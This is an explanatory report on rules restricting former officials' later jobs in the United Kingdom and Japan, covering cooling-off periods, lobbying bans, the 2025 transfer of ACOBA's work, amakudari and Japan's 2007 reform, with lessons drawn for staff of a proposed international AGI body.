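# Rules on officials' later jobs in the United Kingdom, France and Japan, and what they suggest for an international AGI body

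## Why governments restrict officials' later jobs

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and the firms that the office buys from, regulates or advises. Many governments restrict the jobs that ministers, civil servants and military officers can take after they leave. A common restriction is the cooling-off period, a set time after leaving office during which a former official may not start a given job. In 2025, three quarters of the members of the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had cooling-off periods in their regulations, up from 70% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026).

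British, French and Japanese rules on officials' later jobs differ a good deal. In the United Kingdom, officials seek approval under the Business Appointment Rules. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on cases involving the most senior civil servants, as the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) did until it closed. In France, an independent body, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), gives opinions on moves to private firms. It is also a criminal offense, known as pantouflage, for officials to join a firm they recently supervised or contracted with. Japan's rules respond to amakudari, or "descent from heaven", in which retiring officials take posts in firms and bodies linked to their ministry, often with the ministry's help. States that set up an international AGI body, a proposed organization that would build, license or inspect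 AI systems able to do most human intellectual work, would have to decide what rules to set on its staff's later jobs.

### The harms

A company that gives a retiring official a well-paid seat on its board may be rewarding the official for something they did for the company while in office. According to the Civil Service Commission's *BARs Policy Review* (2026), the British rules exist to avoid, among other things, "suspicion that an appointment might be a reward for past favours". Such a reward is a delayed bribe, and it is very hard to prove because neither side needs to write anything down.

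The hope of a job can influence an official's decisions even without a deal, because an official who expects to look for work in an industry has reason to please everyone in it. Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023), a position paper from an anti-corruption group, describes how officials "go soft", writing lax rules to signal sympathy with a sector. The whole sector benefits, so no single firm appears to have traded a job for the favor, which makes checks hard to design. The group complained that British reviewers looked largely at an official's dealings with the prospective employer, when the favor might have gone to the whole industry.

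Other harms begin when the official leaves. One is the loss of inside information, and the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* distinguishes two kinds. Knowledge of unannounced policy lets a firm prepare for a new rule or tender before its rivals hear of it. When a firm learns about its competitors' affairs, it hurts them directly, and they may have given the state their prices and designs only because it asked for them. The other harm is privileged access. Former colleagues take the official's calls because they respect him, like him or want to please him, perhaps without realizing it. A firm that does not employ a former official would be unlikely to get the same hearing.

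Access and inside information lose their value at different speeds. The OECD's *Strengthening the Framework on Pre‑ and Post‑Public Employment in Romania*, a set of recommendations to the Romanian government, suggests that a limit on lobbying may need to last only one or two years, because influence over former colleagues fades. A limit on using inside information should last until the information is public.

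The Civil Service Commission also wants to spare civil servants "unfair questioning or criticism" of their integrity. The rules help honest officials because a move is easier to defend when an outside body has examined it.

### The case for letting people move

The revolving door also has benefits. Ministries need people who understand the industries they deal with, and firms work better with government when some of their staff know how it operates. Transparency International UK, which wants much stricter rules, cites Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which brought government staff together with private supply-chain specialists. The Cabinet Office treats movement into other sectors as a public interest in its own right and says "unjustified public concern" should not frustrate it. Under the *Business Appointment Rules for Ministers*, the adviser who reviews a former minister's job must weigh any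 suspicion against the desirability of former ministers going into business.

Restrictions on later jobs can also make recruitment harder, because people who know that they cannot easily leave may decline to join. *Preventing and Managing Conflicts of Interest in the Public Sector* (2021), a guide from the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, advises governments not to make restrictions so onerous that they deter talented people. This concern explains why governments rarely choose the harshest restrictions available. Economists have studied how many people the rules actually put off.

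### The tools, and what each leaves open

In an invented case, Ruth buys radar for a defense ministry. She ran a tender in which two firms, Aldane and Corvey, submitted confidential prices and designs, and Aldane won. Eight months after the ministry signed the contract, Aldane offers Ruth a job at twice her salary. She may have done nothing wrong, or she may have favored Aldane for a year in the hope of a job. Either way, she knows Corvey's confidential prices.

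The bluntest response is to ban Ruth from ever working for Aldane. With no job there to hope for, she has no reason to win favour with the firm while in office. But every other radar firm could still hire her, so an official who had been lenient towards the whole industry would lose little. A ban on the whole industry would rule out those jobs too, but might leave Ruth without a trade. In practice, bans often have an end date, which in effect makes them waiting periods. For two years after leaving office, Spain's senior officials may not serve private firms affected by their decisions, and for one year, Lithuanian officials may not take posts in bodies they funded or supervised.

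Under a one-year waiting period, Ruth can still join Aldane, but a year later. By then her contacts and knowledge are less useful, because colleagues have changed posts, the prices she knows are out of date, and the next tender may already have started. The delay does much less to prevent a reward, since Aldane can return a favor a year later. Ruth also needs an income while she waits. Spain pays former ministers and state secretaries up to 80% of their old salary for at most 24 months, while Norway pays elected officials during the wait and deducts what they earn elsewhere. The OECD thinks such payments can improve compliance, but that they cost public money and may try the public's patience.

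A lobbying ban bars a former official, for a limited time, from contacting government to influence its decisions for a new employer. Ruth could still start her new job on Monday, but she could not ring her old office to argue for a bigger radar order. She could, however, sit beside the Aldane colleague who makes the call and tell him whom to ask for, which budget has money left and which argument always works on her old boss. Lord Pickles, then ACOBA's chair, asked what a lobbying firm has hired a former official to do if that official may not lobby. Of the 604 roles on which former ministers and senior officials sought ACOBA's advice between January 2017 and June 2022, Transparency International UK counted 151 with an advisory title. We cannot tell from titles alone how many of these roles involved coaching others on lobbying, but they clearly leave room for it. Some direct contact may also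 be allowed. Under the Civil Service Commission's *CSC Bars Glossary* (2025), the Commission may exempt communications that belong to the normal course of the employer's business. Such an exemption would let Ruth talk to her old office about deliveries and repairs, and those conversations could turn into lobbying.

Limits on subject matter are more precise. The ministry could let Ruth work on Aldane's civil aviation products but bar her from the radar contract and from new bids to the ministry. It could also forbid her to represent Aldane in a dispute she had handled for the ministry. Romanian procurement law applies a limit of this type to the employer. For at least 12 months after signing, a winning bidder may not engage people who worked on the tender to help carry out the contract, and a breach ends the contract. This rule would keep Ruth, at month eight, off that contract for at least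 four more months, but would not restrict her other work for Aldane.

The Commission defines privileged information as non-public official information that a person had through office. The limit on this information is the hardest to enforce, because nobody outside Aldane hears what Ruth says in a meeting, and she cannot forget Corvey's price while she helps to set Aldane's next one.

Some limits can begin before Ruth leaves, but only after she speaks up. If she reports Aldane's first approach, her manager can take her off Aldane's files that day. The OECD suggests that an official who gives long enough notice could serve the whole waiting period this way, still in office and on full pay.

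All these conditions only work if somebody knows about the job. Prior approval deals with that by requiring Ruth to apply before she accepts. The review is the weak point, because Ruth fills in the form herself and, if her own ministry decides, the manager who reviews it may be hoping for a similar offer in five years. Pickles has called this the "cohort effect". He told Prospect, for *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026), that each generation of officials takes care of the last one and expects the next to do the same.

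Publication would let outsiders such as Corvey learn that Ruth had moved, and complain if Aldane's next bid looked oddly well informed. But publication alone cannot stop an official from taking a job, and it tends to come late. The British authorities usually release their advice on senior cases only after the official has started the job or someone has announced it.

Spain penalises both the official and the firm that hires them. An official who seriously breaks the rules can lose the right to hold public office for five to ten years, and may have to repay money received during the waiting period or accept a smaller pension. Once the state gazette has published the violation, a firm that hires someone in breach of the waiting period may not contract with any public body while it employs that person, for up to two years after the person left high office. Losing the right to hold office might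 not deter Ruth if she never meant to return to government. Aldane depends on ministry contracts, so the contracting ban would give it a strong reason to check before hiring her. But a ministry with only one radar supplier could hardly enforce the ban.

### Why defense and security are harder

That problem is common in defense, where there are few buyers and few sellers. Transparency International Defence and Security's *Defence Industry Influence on European Policy Agendas* (2021) found in its studies of Germany and Italy that the government is both the industry's main customer and its main regulator. The government also depends on the industry to protect its citizens. Prospect, a British magazine, adds that the British government runs an agency that helps defense firms win export orders. The same officials may therefore bargain with a company and promote it abroad.

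The labor market is just as narrow. Transparency International UK found that 29% of former ministers' and officials' new jobs across all industries overlapped with their old responsibilities, compared with 81% (39 of 48) in defense. The Campaign Against Arms Trade (2024), a pressure group, reports that over 40% of the most senior people who left Britain's Ministry of Defence between 2010 and 2021 went into arms or security roles, including a clear majority of those who had worked most closely with the industry on procurement. The two findings are not wholly independent, because the campaign supplied the data for the first. Both are compatible with officials steering contracts toward future employers, but they are equally what one would expect if someone who has spent thirty years on submarines or missiles has only a handful of possible employers. A strict ban harms such a person far more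 than it harms a tax official, who can work almost anywhere.

Secrecy weakens several of the tools. Publication helps little when rivals, journalists and most members of parliament cannot see what the official knew. More openness does not always fix this. When Germany drafted its most recent defense White Paper (as of 2021) more openly, the technical details moved into confidential annexes, and the public ended up with less information. A limit that lasts until the information becomes public may last for decades if the program is classified. Contracts also take years to develop, so knowledge from office stays useful longer than in most industries. A limit of one or two years might be enough elsewhere but may be too short here.

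Military careers also end early. Most members of the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces, retire in their mid-fifties, which Japan's Ministry of Defense says is needed to keep the force strong. They need second jobs, and the ministry introduces them to openings and coaches them for interviews, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's defence ministry to extend reemployment support for SDF personnel* (2026). In January 2026 the ministry planned a bill to offer that help repeatedly up to the age of 65, partly because it was short of recruits and had filled only 89.1% of its 247,154 posts at the end of fiscal 2024. By August it was considering a separate agency for retired members, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Weighs New Agency to Support Retired SDF Members*. Many of these second jobs may have nothing to do with arms, but a ministry that helps its officers find work is badly placed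 to object to the jobs they take.

The staff of an international AGI body would probably be in a similar position. They would hold secrets about a few frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and those companies would be the most likely to want their skills. The defense record is therefore a better guide for them than the record of the civil service as a whole.

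### What the evidence can establish

Written rules show what a government has forbidden, but little about what former officials do. Official registers show more, because they count applications, approvals and conditions, but they leave out officials who never applied and those who turned down a job because of the rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed 106 applications over three financial years, approved all of them and recorded no breach, according to Prospect. That could be because applicants were careful or because the ministry never checked afterwards. The OECD's 2026 survey found that only 17% of its members track where top officials go, and 14% track where ministers go. The United Kingdom tracks both and France tracks neither, according to the survey. Japan supplied no data.

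Auditors can establish from the files whether anyone followed the procedure, for instance whether a department asked for an application at all. They can seldom tell whether the prospect of a job influenced a contract decision made two years earlier. Journalists and prosecutors sometimes obtain messages and dates that show this, or come close to showing it, in individual cases. But cases become public because something looked wrong, so they can't show how often this happens.

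Researchers can look for statistical signs of influence by comparing many firms that hire former officials with many that do not. It is hard to separate influence from skill, and results from one country may not hold in another. The OECD cites a Korean study of the financial sector in which firms that hired former officials became less likely to receive regulatory penalties, and a similar American study with the opposite result. Both studies cover finance, where far more of the record is public than in defense.

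## The written rules in the United Kingdom

British governments have controlled retired officials' jobs since 1937, and the controls grew out of concern about arms firms. A royal commission, a form of public inquiry, examined the private arms trade in 1935 and 1936. According to an MP's summary in Hansard (1938), the official record of Parliament, the commission concluded that serving and retired officials should join arms firms only with the approval of their department's minister. The government replied that the question needed careful study. In July 1937, according to Hansard (1937), the prime minister announced that the study was complete and that a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, would set out the results.

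The White Paper covered not only arms firms but any business that held government contracts, received subsidies, loans or guarantees, had the government as a shareholder, or stood in some other special relationship with a department. For two years after retiring, senior officers needed their minister's assent before they joined such a business, and the minister had to consult the Treasury. The requirement applied to assistant under-secretaries in the civil service, to rear-admirals, major-generals and air vice-marshals in the forces, to everyone above those ranks, and to holders of certain technical posts. The government said such jobs were not improper in themselves, but it wanted to leave no room for the suggestion, "however unjustified", that hopes of a job had swayed officers in their dealings with business. The Law Revision & Legislative Services Commission's *Conflicts of Interest Among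 Government Officers and Employees in Great Britain* (1957), a memorandum for an American ethics inquiry, reprints the White Paper.

The rules soon proved limited. The MP who cited the royal commission in 1938 asked whether the home secretary had allowed a former head of the Home Office to become a director of Vickers, an arms maker. A minister replied that the man had needed no permission. He had left the home civil service in 1932 to govern Bengal, so the two-year period had ended. The rules also did not cover ministers. In 1940 the air secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, said in Hansard's *Air Ministry* that the procedure was "obviously inapplicable to Ministers", who should look to the traditional standards of public life.

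The Civil Service World article *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) dates the present rules to 1975, when the government set up ACOBA to give outside advice on senior cases. The 1937 paper already contained the two-year limit, the duty to ask first and the concern about appearances, and ACOBA added a reviewer outside the department.

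### The transfer of October 2025

The government announced on 21 July 2025 that it would close ACOBA, and the committee's work passed to two other offices on 13 October, according to ACOBA (2025). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who also advises the prime minister on whether ministers have kept to their code of conduct. The most senior civil servants and the most senior special advisers, who are political appointees working for ministers, apply through their departments to the Civil Service Commission, which previously mainly regulated recruitment.

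*Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Pat McFadden, the minister who arranged the transfer, thought the old system was too slow. He argued that people waited weeks or months for a decision, which put some of them off government jobs. He also expected fewer breaches under a quicker process, because applicants would have less reason to ignore it. The Commission accepted the work but asked for revised rules before it started, and for enough money to do the job. Alex Burghart, an opposition politician, objected that the Commission exists to ensure that civil servants are appointed on merit, whereas ministers choose special advisers without competition.

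The transfer needed no new law. In *Civil Service Commission*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds (2025) cited section 17 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, under which the government invited the Commission to take on the work and the Commission agreed. Under an earlier Cabinet Office version of the rules, ACOBA advised and the prime minister decided. The prime minister still decides, so the main change for senior civil servants is who gives the advice.

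Former ministers have their own version of the rules, which bars them from lobbying government for two years and requires them to seek advice on any job they want to take in that time, according to *Jobs after government*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. The independent adviser can recommend a delay or limits on the work and, in exceptional cases, recommend against the job.

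### How an application works

The rules apply to every civil servant, including people on fixed-term contracts and on secondment to other organizations. The requirements depend on grade, and for someone on temporary promotion, that means the temporary grade. Permanent secretaries run departments, and directors general rank just below them. Directors and deputy directors make up the rest of the Senior Civil Service.

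| Grade | How long the rules apply | Jobs that need an application | Who advises | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | All | Civil Service Commission | Prime minister, or the first minister for Scottish and Welsh officials |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Those that meet a trigger | The department | The department |
| Lower grades | One year, exceptionally two | Those that meet a trigger | The department | The department |
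| Most senior special advisers | Two years | All, except work for their party | Civil Service Commission | The department's permanent secretary |
| Other special advisers | One or two years | All, except work for their party | The department | The department's permanent secretary |

The Cabinet Office lists seven triggers for the grades below director general. An official must apply if any of these is true:

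- In the last two years, the official helped to develop policy affecting the prospective employer, or had access to unannounced policy or other privileged information affecting it.
- In the last two years, the official was responsible for regulatory or other decisions affecting the employer.
- In the last two years, the official had any official dealings with the employer.
- At any time in a civil service career, the official had continued or repeated dealings with the employer.
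- The official had access to commercially sensitive information about the employer's competitors.
- The new job would involve lobbying the government.
- The new job is consultancy, and in the last two years the official dealt with outside organizations in the same field.

If Ruth, the invented radar buyer, worked for the British government, she would have to apply before joining Aldane, because she had dealings with the firm and chose it in a tender. She would probably also have to apply before joining a third radar maker that had never bid, because she knows what two of its competitors charge. A job with a supermarket chain would probably meet none of the triggers. Neither would a job with a firm she had dealt with once, three years before she left, provided that she held no secrets about its rivals and would not be lobbying.

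The triggers depend heavily on the official's own honesty and memory. Ruth has to read the list, decide whether it fits her and check her view with her line manager and the human resources team, who can correct her only if they know which firms she dealt with. This problem doesn't arise for directors general, because they must apply for every new job, paid or unpaid.

Applicants then choose between two forms. The short Level 1 form covers work that the Cabinet Office considers less risky, such as unpaid roles, charity trusteeships, teaching and research, journalism, and joining a speakers' agency. All other paid work, including setting up a consultancy, needs the longer Level 2 form. A job still counts as paid if the applicant gives the salary to charity. A single speech or newspaper article needs no application.

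For a director general or permanent secretary, a Level 2 application goes through these steps:

1. The applicant fills in the first two parts of the form, and an official who is normally in the applicant's line of management countersigns it.
2. The department completes the form and sends it to the Commission.
3. The Commission asks the departments concerned for any facts it still needs.
4. Commissioners consider the risks and the conditions. Stuart (2025), in *Advising on exits*, an article by the Commission's head, describes a panel of three commissioners and herself overseeing this work.
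5. The Commission sends the applicant a provisional recommendation. The applicant can ask questions, supply more information, or agree to the conditions.
6. The Commission sends its final advice to the prime minister, who decides.
7. The Commission tells the new employer about the advice and publishes it once the applicant has started the job or someone has announced it.

An applicant may not sign a contract with the new employer before the Commission gives its decision. The Commission relies on what the applicant and the old department tell it. If the applicant decides against the new job, the Commission normally publishes nothing, so outsiders are unlikely to learn of the moves that the process stopped.

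For directors and deputy directors, departments decide and publish only a summary. Below those grades, the rules require no publication.

### The conditions

The decision-maker can approve a job outright or attach conditions. Permanent secretaries and directors general should expect a standard set of conditions in every case, though the Commission may waive some of them if it thinks nobody could reasonably object.

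Former officials may use the skills they gained in government, but they may never use or disclose privileged information, meaning official information that is not public. Other conditions can last at most two years from the last day of paid service, whenever the new job starts. Somebody who joins a firm twenty months after leaving is therefore subject to them for at most four months.

Permanent secretaries also have to wait at least three months before starting any outside job. The Commission can recommend waiving the wait if the job raises no concern, or extending it up to the two-year maximum. Directors general and everyone below them have no minimum wait. Military officers of lower rank appear to have none either. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD business appointment rules* (2026) lists decisions on their jobs, including one on a brigadier who started work at a defense company three days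 after leaving the service.

The lobbying ban normally lasts two years for the two top grades. Its effect depends mostly on the line between lobbying and routine contact. The Cabinet Office lets former officials answer a government request, attend a meeting to which officials invited them, or pass on factual updates through existing channels. They may not ask for a meeting, make introductions for their employer, ask the government for a decision, or promote the employer's position outside a formal consultation. Whether contact is allowed therefore depends largely on who initiates it. A former official can join a roundtable if a minister asks, which still gives the employer some access.

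The Cabinet Office also limits former officials' ability to coach colleagues who lobby. It expects applicants to avoid in-house lobbying jobs, and to join a lobbying firm only if the firm commits to keeping them separate from its lobbying work. But many companies lobby without having a lobbying department, and a strategy adviser is not obviously in a lobbying job.

A separate condition bars former officials in the top grades from working or advising on bids for government money or contracts. They may work on the subject of a contract that their new employer already holds, as long as they use no privileged information or official contacts. If Ruth were senior enough for this condition to apply, she could help Aldane build the radar she had bought, but could not help it bid for the next one. This suits a company with a long contract, because it can use her expertise immediately.

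Where a new job overlaps strongly with the old one, the Commission or department can add limits on particular sectors, subjects or policy areas. Independent consultants must return for advice on every client. Someone who joins a large consulting firm normally gets a general restriction on the scope of the work instead, because nobody can list the firm's future clients in advance. This restriction is easier to administer, but the former official has to judge whether it covers each new client.

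The harshest finding is that a job is unsuitable. The Cabinet Office accepts that a delay or conditions cannot always deal with the risk, for instance when the applicant has seen commercial secrets. The department or the Commission will then advise against the job. In cases that go to the prime minister, the Commission adds to its advice that it considers the job unsuitable, and the prime minister can disagree.

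The Cabinet Office expects officials not to work in a sector for which they "held regulatory or commercial responsibility". It allows exceptions when the applicant and department can show that the job gives no reasonable cause for concern, and it counts a return to a former profession in the applicant's favor. How strict the rule is therefore depends largely on how readily reviewers grant exceptions. A former radar engineer who spent five years in procurement has a better case for returning to industry than a career civil servant has for moving there, although both may know the same prices.

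### Pay during a wait

Nobody has a right to pay during a waiting period. The department should first try to find the person other work in government for that time. If it has nothing suitable, it can consider compensation but must consult the Cabinet Office. One factor in that decision is whether the person could reasonably have expected a waiting period. This presumably weakens the claims of permanent secretaries, who know about the three-month minimum when they take the post.

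The Cabinet Office sets no rate of pay for the waiting period, whereas Spain pays former ministers up to 80% of their old salary. This discretion saves money when a rich company is about to hire the official anyway, but it leaves officials unsure, when they take a post, whether a long wait would cost them a year's income. Reviewers may also hesitate to recommend a long wait if they doubt that the department will pay for it.

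### The armed forces and the intelligence agencies

The Cabinet Office notes that the rules also bind members of the armed forces and diplomats. Their services and the intelligence agencies have equivalent versions. Generals and admirals of three-star rank and above, the counterparts of directors general and permanent secretaries, must seek advice on every new job for two years.

Until October 2025, ACOBA advised on these cases. The Civil Service Commission's *Sanders, Patrick* records one of ACOBA's last pieces of advice, given in September 2025 to a former head of the army who was joining STARK, a defense company. The government published ACOBA's *Advice letter* on a former chief of the Secret Intelligence Service, MI6, which dealt with a post at the bank Goldman Sachs. An outside committee thus examined jobs taken by people who had held some of the state's most sensitive posts, and the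 public could read its reasoning.

The Commission did not take over responsibility for senior leavers from the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Cabinet Office guidance refers them to their own departments' human resources teams or internal websites. The Institute for Government describes them as Crown servants outside the Commission's scope and says that the Ministry of Defence oversees military leavers. This only partly explains why they are handled separately, because the government did extend the Commission's work to special advisers, whom it had never overseen.

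Three cases from the Ministry of Defence show the result. The Civil Service Commission's *Paid appointment with Baringa Partners LLP* (2026) deals with a former second permanent secretary at the ministry, a civilian, whose application went to the Commission. The Ministry of Defence's *Business Appointment Application* (2026) deals with a lieutenant general, a former Chief of Joint Operations, who wanted to advise AeroMed Group, an American supplier of aircraft parts. The ministry assessed that application itself. It also assessed the one in a second *Business Appointment Application* (2026), from a vice admiral who was joining a consulting firm. Senior officers are now in roughly the same position as their predecessors in 1937, when the ministry that had employed them also approved their later jobs.

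The ministry let the lieutenant general work for AeroMed but imposed conditions for two years. It took account of ACOBA's earlier advice on senior defense leavers and barred him from advising AeroMed on buying companies in the ministry's supply chain. Its ban on using contacts to win business also covers foreign governments, unlike the standard ban for civil servants. The case was fairly easy, though, because the ministry had no contracts with AeroMed.

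Harder cases will involve jobs at companies that supply the ministry, because the ministry depends on some of them. The officials who assess a general's application may have served under him, and may hope for similar jobs. ACOBA's members could be lenient too, but they did not work for the ministry. The Cabinet Office guidance names no outside reviewer to take their place.

Even while ACOBA existed, the Ministry of Defence made the decisions for one- and two-star officers. In the decisions it completed between October and December 2025, most limits on lobbying and bids last twelve months, half the maximum. Some conditions were tailored to the case. The ministry asked an air commodore who was joining Lockheed Martin UK to stay out of the company's strategy work until January 2026, or until the government had published its defense investment plan if that came later. The OECD suggests this kind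 of limit for inside information. One decision, on consultancy work that began six weeks after ACOBA closed, still contained an instruction for three- and four-star officers to seek ACOBA's clearance for each client.

### Legal status and breaches

The Business Appointment Rules are not law. The government of the day writes and can change them, and ACOBA's advice had no basis in law either, as the Institute for Government points out. The Commission is a statutory body, but Stuart says the rules "belong to the government". The prime minister's approval is therefore permission under a code of conduct, and a former official who starts a job without it does not break the law merely by doing so.

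The Cabinet Office considers starting or announcing a job before receiving final advice a breach. ACOBA could record a breach and report the facts to Cabinet Office ministers, who decided whether to act. The Commission will publish breaches on its website and in its annual report. Publicity may hurt a former permanent secretary who wants a seat in the House of Lords or another public post, but it matters much less to someone who has left public life.

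Under the rules, reviewers do not normally accept an application once the job has begun, which is meant to make people apply in time. McFadden called a blanket refusal counterproductive, because people who broke the rules could then work without any conditions. Markson reports that he asked the Commission to advise late applicants who admit the mistake and agree to follow the process. The text that the Cabinet Office reissued in October 2025 still has the old wording.

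Ministers now face some financial pressure. On the day ACOBA closed, Thomas-Symonds (2025) announced a revised ministerial code under which ministers should forgo their severance pay if they leave after a serious breach of the code. McFadden had said that the government would also ask for the money back after a serious breach of the Business Appointment Rules. Severance is worth three months' salary, and the government cannot force a former minister to repay it without new legislation. The rules for civil servants contain no financial penalty. In June 2026 the Civil Service Commission opened a consultation on changes to the revolving-door rules (Markson, 2026), and in July the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards watchdog, urged the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions.

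Other pressures encourage compliance without a penalty. Departments tell key staff which former colleagues are under a lobbying ban, so staff know to end a call from one of them. Departments also tell the new employer about the conditions, which a company that sells to the government has reason to respect. The Official Secrets Act, which is criminal law, still binds people who held secrets.

Writing the rules into employment contracts could give them more force. Special advisers' contracts already require them to apply under the rules. Rishi Sunak's government, which left office in 2024, promised to spell out the rules in civil servants' contracts too, but the Institute for Government found that the next government had not said whether this had been done.

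## The written rules in Japan

Japan's rules on officials' later jobs are in a statute, the National Public Service Act, and breaking some of them is a crime. British reviewers look mainly for individual officials who might have favored a future employer. In Japan, the ministries themselves found jobs for their retirees and came to rely on those jobs to manage their staff.

### Amakudari as a personnel system

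According to a paper in the proceedings of the *ACCSM+3 International Symposium*, an Asian conference on the civil service, the promotion system led to amakudari. Each ministry managed its own staff. "Careers", the officials who had passed the hardest entrance examination, changed posts every year or two and were promoted together with everyone who had joined in the same year, until they became division directors in their forties. Ministries had few posts above that level, so those who missed the next promotion had to retire early. When one official became administrative vice-minister, the highest civil servant in a ministry, the others from their year retired.

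Ministries arranged jobs for the officials they pushed out. Critics complained that these jobs came with better pay and retirement benefits than people got when they moved between private-sector jobs, and the most successful officials received the best terms. The jobs therefore worked rather like deferred pay. Officials had good reason to stay loyal to their ministry, because it would choose their next employer as well as their next post within the ministry.

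This arrangement can distort decisions even if nobody strikes a deal over a particular job. A firm that hires a retiree does the whole ministry a favor, and the ministry can return it through permits or contracts the retiree never worked on. Suppose Ruth had never dealt with Aldane, and her ministry sent her there because Aldane had asked for somebody. A reviewer who checked only Ruth's own dealings with the firm would find nothing wrong.

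The government has since reduced the need for such jobs. It is raising the civil service retirement age in steps, from 61 in 2023 to 65 in 2031, according to the English text of the act on Japanese Law Translation, a government website. Most managers must move to a lower post at 60, and vice-ministers at 62, so a ministry can free a senior post without sending its holder to a company.

### The old two-year ban

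The Japanese Cabinet Office's *国家公務員の再就職に関する規制について*, a one-page comparison of the old and new rules, describes the law before the reform. For two years after leaving, officials could not take a post in a profit-making company with close ties to any government body where they had worked in their last five years of service. The National Personnel Authority, an independent body that oversees civil service employment, could lift the ban for a particular job. The law had no other restriction on later jobs, so a ministry could ask a company to hire its people, officials could look for work at firms they regulated, and retirees could press old colleagues for contracts. The ban also did not cover non-profit bodies, where ministries sent some retirees.

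In defense, retirees' own organization approved their new jobs, even at companies it bought from. The Japan Times reported in 2006 that the head of the Defense Agency, now the Ministry of Defense, had approved the private-sector jobs that 106 former senior officials took in 2005, 42 of them at the agency's top 20 contractors. The chiefs of staff of the three armed services approved the jobs of about 746 others. The agency said it had "mediated" the senior officials' offers, and thought it "natural" that many of them joined companies it already dealt with, where they could use their expertise.

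Many people in Japan had long seen amakudari as a source of corruption. One possible response was to make officials wait longer before taking such jobs. In 2006, staff of the Defense Facilities Administration Agency faced a possible five-year wait before they could seek jobs in construction firms they had overseen. The Diet, Japan's parliament, chose a different approach for the civil service as a whole.

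### What the 2007 reform forbids

An amendment to the National Public Service Act became law in July 2007, and its main rules took effect on 31 December 2008. It ended the two-year ban on joining connected companies. According to Cabinet Office notes, ministries could still find jobs for retirees, with approval, until the end of 2009. Since then, the law has let most officials take any job after leaving, but has restricted how they and their colleagues may arrange it and what they may do for the new employer.

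The placement ban deals most directly with amakudari. An official may not ask a company to hire another official or a former one, give it information about such a person to help them get a job, or ask it about vacancies for them. The ban applies even if the company has no connection with the official's work and the person concerned comes from another ministry. It now covers non-profit corporations as well.

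In its 2023 guide for officials, Japan's Cabinet Office broadly interprets the ban on helping colleagues into jobs. An official breaks the rule by answering a company's question if they realize that the answer will probably lead to a job and accept that result. In an example drawn from real breaches, a company says that it wants to hire a former official and asks what he is doing now. The serving official breaks the rule by replying that the man has left his last post and is probably out of work. If an outsider asks for a former colleague's contact details, the Cabinet Office advises the official to confirm first that the inquiry is not about a job, and then to pass the outsider's details to the former colleague, who can decide whether to call. Officials cannot ask for permission to help a colleague into a job, because the ban has no approval procedure, according to Cabinet Office guidance.

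The act does not treat international organizations as companies or corporations for these purposes, so Japanese ministries may still recommend their people for posts at an international body. If Japan joined an international AGI body, this rule would not stop its ministries from using the body's posts for their retirees.

Under the job-seeking ban, officials may not, while in office, send their own details to an interested firm, ask it about a position for themselves, or agree to join it. A firm is "interested" if the official's current duties involve inspecting it, penalizing it, instructing it informally, investigating it for a crime, or giving it a permit, subsidy or contract. Junior staff, up to the level of subsection chief in a ministry's headquarters, are exempt.

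Hints can also break the rule. Investigators have found breaches where officials told firms that they were about to retire, or that a transfer would soon end the conflict of interest, and asked to meet the head of the company. Officials can read job advertisements, but registering on a recruitment site may break the rule if the site passes their profile to an interested firm.

The Cabinet Office judges the conflict by the official's duties at the time of the job search. If Ruth worked in Japan and were senior enough, she could not discuss Aldane's offer while her post involved its contract. She could discuss it after transferring to a department that had no dealings with Aldane, or she could resign and apply a few days later. In Britain, she would still have to seek approval, because the triggers cover the previous two years and, where she had repeated dealings with a firm, her whole career.

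Japan also has a lobbying ban, but it covers fewer subjects than the British one. Former officials may not press their old colleagues about contracts with their new employer or rulings that affect it, such as permits and penalties. The scope of the ban depends on the post they held.

| Former official | Who they may not press | Subject | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Staff of bureaus where they worked in their last five years | Contracts and rulings within their duties in those years | Two years |
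| Heads of divisions and departments | Also staff of bureaus where they held that rank earlier | Also contracts and rulings within their duties in those posts | Two years |
| Vice-ministers and heads of bureaus | Staff of the whole ministry | All contracts and rulings under the ministry's control | Two years |
| Anyone who took the final decision on a contract or ruling | Staff of the whole ministry | That contract or ruling | No limit |

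The rule in the last row is stricter than anything in the British rules, whose lobbying ban ends after two years at most. In other ways Japan's rules are looser. They do not cover lobbying about a bill, a budget or a general policy, and they let a former official lobby a different ministry. Former officials may also work on bids, and may contact their old ministry when they need to in order to take part in competitive bidding. Ruth could help Aldane win the next radar tender, as long as she did not ask her old bureau for favors or for unpublished information about the tender.

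Serving officials must report any forbidden request from a former colleague, even if the requested act was lawful, and can face discipline if they do not. It makes sense to put the duty on them because their careers are still at stake and the ministry can no longer discipline the former colleague.

The general duty of secrecy covers inside information. Officials may not divulge secrets they learned at work, even after they leave, and the penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥500,000. It is less clear that the duty would stop Ruth from using Corvey's prices to set Aldane's if she told no one. The British conditions expressly forbid both using and disclosing such information, but they are not criminal law.

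### Notification, the Commission and the job center

Officials still have to report their later jobs, although they seldom need approval for them. An official who accepts a future job before leaving office must tell their ministry, normally within a week, and the ministry must then take the conflict of interest into account when assigning their duties. For two years after leaving, former managers must report each new job to the government. They must report senior posts in public corporations and certain other bodies close to the state in advance, and most other jobs within about a month of starting. The government publishes this information every quarter and every year.

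The Re-employment Surveillance Commission enforces the rules. It belongs to the Cabinet Office, but its chair and four part-time members exercise their powers independently. The prime minister appoints them for three years with the consent of both houses of the Diet, and may not choose former civil servants or members of the Self-Defense Forces, apart from former prosecutors and a few others. The same restriction applies to the Commission's inspectors. Pickles's "cohort effect", in which each generation of officials looks after the previous one, should therefore be weaker in the Commission than in a ministry that reviews its own people.

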